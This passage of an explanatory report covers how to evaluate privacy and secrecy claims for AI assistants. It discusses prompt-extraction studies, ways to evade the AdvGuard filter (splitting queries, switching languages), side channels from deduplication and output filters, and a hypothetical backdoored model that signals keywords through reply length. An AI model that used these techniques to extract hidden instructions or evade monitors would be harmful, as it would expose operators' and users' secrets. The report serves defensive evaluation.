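That leaves a classifier that checks each query by itself. In one test it caught 69% of attack queries, which would let about 93 of the 300 through. In another test, with different attacks, it caught at least 95%, which would let at most about 15 through. The researchers argue that splitting up an attack makes it less efficient. This is plausible, but they ran every attack within a single user's session.

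The choice of attacks and measures also limits the findings. The researchers used published attacks in their default configurations. Two of these adjusted to AdvGuard's responses, but nobody redesigned them to avoid its particular checks. All the prompts were in English, and the protected models were small or old, including GPT-2. For Qwen 2.5, exact leakage under one attack was only 1%, but the recovered text scored 0.52 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. Some of that overlap may be stock phrasing. The results are good evidence that AdvGuard reduces verbatim leakage to one customer who uses these attacks, but weaker evidence about paraphrases or attackers who write in other languages.

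The capture-the-flag study by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues gives its attacker more freedom over wording and language, but tests models without the filters that a real application might add. It leaves out attacks through documents, tools and memory, and doesn't test side channels systematically.

The study's capture counts also can't be used to rank the techniques, because of the order in which the attacks were run. Each model was dropped from testing as soon as it revealed its code, so later techniques were tried only on models that had resisted the earlier ones. A technique may have few captures because its targets were harder.

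The next table adds two evaluations from earlier sections, the AgentLeak benchmark and the study of web trackers by Bekos and colleagues.

| Evaluation | Views tested | Left out | What finding no leak would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGuard | Replies and refusals in one session | Side channels, cooperating accounts, documents and tools | These attacks did not recover the prompt from one account |
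| Capture-the-flag study | Chat replies | Systematic side-channel tests, indirect attacks, real secrets | The attempted techniques did not produce an exact copy of the code |
| AgentLeak | Final outputs, agent messages and shared memory; tools and logs in a smaller sample | Who can actually read each channel | The detector found no unnecessary private data in those channels |
| Web trackers | Traffic from the user's browser | Data that providers forward from their own servers | The tested actions sent no recognisable prompt or title from the browser |

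A company with four clean results of this kind still couldn't claim that its assistant keeps secrets in general. For example, none of these studies measured what a network carrier could learn from encrypted packets.

### The evaluator's access is not the attacker's

An evaluator often needs to see more than the attacker does. In the capture-the-flag study, the scoring program needed the secret code to recognise it in a reply. The program replaced the code with a placeholder before the attacking agent saw the reply, so the agent learned that it had succeeded but not what the code was. Otherwise the agent might have carried the code from one conversation into another.

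In the AdvGuard tests, the attacker saw replies, the filter received only queries, and the researchers later compared the replies with the true system prompt. Calling the whole evaluation "black-box" would describe only the attacker's view.

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts for a Google-supported project at RUSI, a British defence think tank, and describe three levels of evaluator access. The lowest lets evaluators query the model and read basic documentation. The middle level can add log-probabilities, fuller documentation and permission to fine-tune the model (train it further). The highest gives evaluators the weights, activations, training data and development records. Because fine-tuning changes the model, these levels mix what evaluators can see with what they can influence. Hurel and colleagues also list the access item by item, separating reading a model's internals from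 changing them. That list is more useful for writing a test plan.

The argument for giving evaluators more access than the expected attacker starts with the limits of testing a model on a sample of inputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and others that Hurel and colleagues summarise, argues that evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, that their expectations influence which ones they choose, and that they may misjudge why the model responded as it did.

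Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, add that a model may behave differently in different applications. Access to its internals could reveal a harmful ability that the tested application does not trigger. They also suggest using gradients to look for backdoors. If a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 triggers the hidden behaviour, there are 125 trillion possibilities, so an evaluator who only sends prompts is unlikely to find the right one. The reviewers of WhatsApp's private AI service imagined a model that signals certain keywords through the length of its replies. An evaluator with the weights would have a better chance of detecting such a model, although current methods offer no guarantee.

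More access is also useful when an attack fails. If an evaluator who can read activations tries to recover a secret and fails, that is evidence that customers who see only text would fail too, but only if the attempt was serious. Carlini and Nasr's search using a model's weights failed even though a simpler attack without them had already worked.

#### The objections

Developers have good reason to worry that evaluators will expose their secrets. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as medium when evaluators can only send queries and high when they can read the model's internals. They call these ratings indicative and give no probabilities. They suggest controls such as credentials that expire automatically, recorded sessions, and test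 environments that block file exports.

Developers can also let evaluators run analyses without giving them a copy of the model. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access. They prefer that evaluators work on the developer's premises, but think this is difficult across borders without an international agreement. For remote work, they favour trusted execution environments, though in early 2025 they were unsure whether these could handle models with billions of parameters. Commercial services have since run large language models on such hardware. But if the evaluator keeps the machine, the developer relies on the hardware to protect the model from someone with physical access, and chip makers don't promise that protection.

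Cost is a stronger objection to some kinds of access than to others. A secure room, specialist staff and weeks of work on a model's internals may be too expensive for a small company. But the company behind the human-resources chatbot can already read its own system prompt, logs and tool requests, so giving them to an evaluator would cost little. For this claim, those records would probably be more useful than the model's weights.

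Evaluators with special access may report problems that no real attacker could exploit. They can reduce this risk by repeating each finding from the attacker's position. Suppose an evaluator uses the weights to find a strange sentence that makes the chatbot print its instructions. If the sentence also works in the ordinary chat window, any employee who learns it can use it. If the attack works only while the evaluator is reading activations, it belongs in a report that treats the cloud operator as the attacker. Finding the sentence without the weights may still be hard, so the report should also state what access the search required.

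### When a protected model leaks through its system

A correct guarantee about a model can fail once a developer adds filters around it. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with attackers who see only a system's ordinary outputs. The paper uses "side channel" to cover extra leakage from components around the model, not just leakage through timing or power use.

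One such component removes duplicates from the training data. Deduplication normally helps privacy, because models are more likely to memorise repeated records. Suppose the clinic uses it and also accepts photographs from volunteers. An attacker who wants to know whether a patient's photograph is in the training set can upload a copy with the wrong diagnosis. If the original is already there, a filter that deletes every copy of a duplicated photograph removes both. The attacker then queries the trained model. If it didn't learn the wrong diagnosis, the patient's photograph was probably in the data.

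A filter that keeps one photograph from each group of duplicates is harder to exploit, because the attacker's copy might be the one that survives. The researchers got around this by planting several images that resemble the target but not each other. The filter represents each image as a vector and treats two images as duplicates if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, is at least 0.9. The attacker designs images whose similarity to the target is 0.9 but whose similarity to each other is only

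0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

Without the target, the filter keeps all of the planted images. With the target, it sees one large group and keeps only one image.

The test used CIFAR-10 and models trained without differential privacy. The table shows the share of members that each attack found while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members.

| Attack | No deduplication | One image kept per group |
|---|---|---|
| No planted images | 6.2% | 6.5% |
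| Older attack with several identical planted copies | 30.5% | 0.1% |
| New attack with eight near-duplicates | Not given | 96.0% |

An evaluator who tried only the older attack would have concluded that deduplication stopped it completely. The filter removed the attack's identical copies whether or not the target was present, so the copies carried no information.

Debenedetti and colleagues also report that deduplication before differentially private training invalidates the privacy guarantee. The guarantee limits the effect of one record in the data that reaches the training program. If the filter deletes whole groups, adding one patient's photograph can remove eight planted images, so the two training sets differ by eight records. An ε of 1 for one record then becomes a bound of 8 for the change. The limit on how much the odds can shift rises from a factor of about 2.7 to nearly 3,000,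 and the attacker can raise it further by planting more images. (These factors are what the proof would still allow, not measured leakage.)

The training program in this example can be correct, but its guarantee covers only the filtered data, so it is a mistake to apply it to the raw data. The gradient filter by Modi and colleagues avoids this problem because adding one record to their data changes the filtered set by only one record. A claim about the whole system needs a proof that starts with the raw data and covers every step up to the released model.

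Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because repeated records leak so much information and differential privacy works poorly without deduplication, so the clinic shouldn't simply stop. It could instead control who adds data, or look for a deduplication method with its own proof.

Filters on a running service can also leak information. Some services block replies that copy their training data word for word. An attacker can get the model to repeat a chosen passage and see whether the filter blocks it. If it doesn't, the passage probably wasn't in the protected data. Debenedetti and colleagues used this kind of test to find the exact cutoff date of GitHub Copilot's training data. In a separate test on a public language model, they recovered private cryptographic keys from the training set with an attack that didn't depend on the model having memorised them.

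A provider using AdvGuard could catch cooperating accounts by comparing queries from all its customers, but this would create a privacy risk. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that when a filter combines information from different users, an attacker can send carefully chosen queries and learn from the filter's responses what other people have asked. The provider would need to test the new filter against attackers trying to spy on customers as well as those trying to extract the system prompt.

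### How to test an assumption about the observer

An evaluator can start by following one request through the system and listing what each party receives from it. For the human-resources chatbot, the list should include the text, refusals, error messages, response times and any statistics the service returns, along with tool requests, logs and traffic from scripts on the page. A filter needs its own entry because an attacker may be able to see when it blocks something.

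The evaluator next records each channel during the same set of requests. Searching the recordings for the system prompt will find copies in text, but not information in timings or packet sizes. For those channels, the evaluator can prepare two system prompts that differ only in the secret, such as whether the company is closing its office in Lyon or Turin, and choose one at random for each trial. The evaluator then trains a classifier on some of the recordings and uses it to predict the office in the rest.

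If the classifier is right in 60% of a very large number of new trials, the total variation distance between the two versions is at least

2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20

In a test with only 400 trials, guessing would often produce a score anywhere from 45% to 55%, so 53% would be little evidence of a leak, and 50% wouldn't rule one out. The test also covers only this pair of prompts, and a secret that changes the length of the replies may be easier to detect.

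The evaluator should then let the attacker observe more in stages, while keeping the attacker's prior knowledge and number of queries the same. The attacker might first see only the text, then also timings, any log-probabilities, tool requests and finally the logs. If the secret becomes easy to recover only when the attacker sees tool requests, the security claim depends on keeping those requests private. The company can then check who runs the tools.

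Each view also needs an attack adapted to the defence. The older attack on deduplication shows how misleading the results of an unadapted attack can be. For AdvGuard, an adapted attacker would know about the limit of 30 linked queries and try to stay below it, perhaps by alternating between unrelated subjects, writing in several languages or waiting for the provider to clear the session history. The evaluation should report that it tested these methods, even if some fail.

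An attacker may be able to see something that the threat model excludes. If the company says that employees can't see log-probabilities, the evaluator should log in as an employee and request them. If it says that contractors see only shortened logs, the evaluator should look at a contractor's screen. Some exclusions, such as AdvGuard's exclusion of cooperating accounts, may have no barrier that enforces them.

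The same check applies to the evaluation itself. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues stored the secret code in a folder and used a notice to tell the attacking agent not to open it. The notice alone would have been a weak barrier, because the study is about models that fail to follow instructions. The human researcher therefore reviewed every session's transcripts and confirmed that none of the captures had used the folder.

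Finally, the evaluator has to decide which changes will make the result out of date. A new model is an obvious example, but a provider can also change a model without changing its name. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues fixed their catalogue as of 6 October 2026 and caution that the same model identifier may later refer to a different version. Other changes that require a new test include streaming replies, sharing a cache, adding a tool, hiring a new logging company and installing an analytics script. The evaluator doesn't have to repeat every test each time. A new analytics script requires rechecking browser traffic, while a new model probably requires repeating all the extraction attacks.

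### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose the company has followed this procedure and wants to replace the sentence "The assistant does not reveal its instructions." With invented but realistic figures, it could write:

> This claim concerns an employee with one account who knows how the assistant and its filters work but has not seen its instructions. The employee sees the text of replies and refusals. In 300 independent campaigns, each with up to 50 adaptive queries, no reply contained eight consecutive words of the instructions or the substance of any of their 12 confidential rules. Two reviewers who had the instructions checked every reply. The 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 1% per campaign, for campaigns drawn from the same mix of attacks. The tests did not cover timing, accounts that work together or instructions hidden in staff documents. Support contractors can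 read the assistant's instructions in the logs. The company will repeat the relevant tests after any change to the model, instructions, filters, tools or information that the service returns, and at least every six months.

The upper limit comes from asking how high the success rate could be if 300 failures in a row still had a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

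With no successes in 300 campaigns, the upper limit on the success rate is just under 1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. One success would have raised the limit to about 1.6%.

The company counts campaigns because an attacker can send more than one query. If it had instead sent 300 separate queries and found no leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate would be 1% per query. An attacker who sends 50 queries could then succeed up to about 39% of the time, if the queries are independent. The claim therefore has to include the query budget. Even a 1% success rate per campaign could mean ten successful attackers out of 1,000.

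The trials also have to be independent. If the evaluator had reached 300 campaigns by writing ten attacks and running each 30 times, and each attack either always worked or always failed, the repeats would add no information about other attacks. The evaluator would effectively have ten trials, and the upper limit would be 26%. Drawing new attacks for each campaign avoids this problem, but the result still applies only to that source of attacks. A better technique published the following week could succeed every time without contradicting the original result.

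Missed leaks also raise the upper limit. Huang and colleagues' exact-match check missed 12% of leaks. If the company's reviewers missed the same share of successful campaigns, the limit would rise from 0.99% to about 1.13%. The evaluator can estimate the reviewers' miss rate by mixing known leaks into the replies and counting how many the reviewers find.

The sentence about the contractors is there because their access is a known route to the instructions, not a gap in the tests. If the company listed the contractors only as "out of scope", readers might assume that nobody had checked whether the contractors could see the instructions. The company could remove the sentence if it stopped logging system prompts and either deleted the old logs or restricted access to them.
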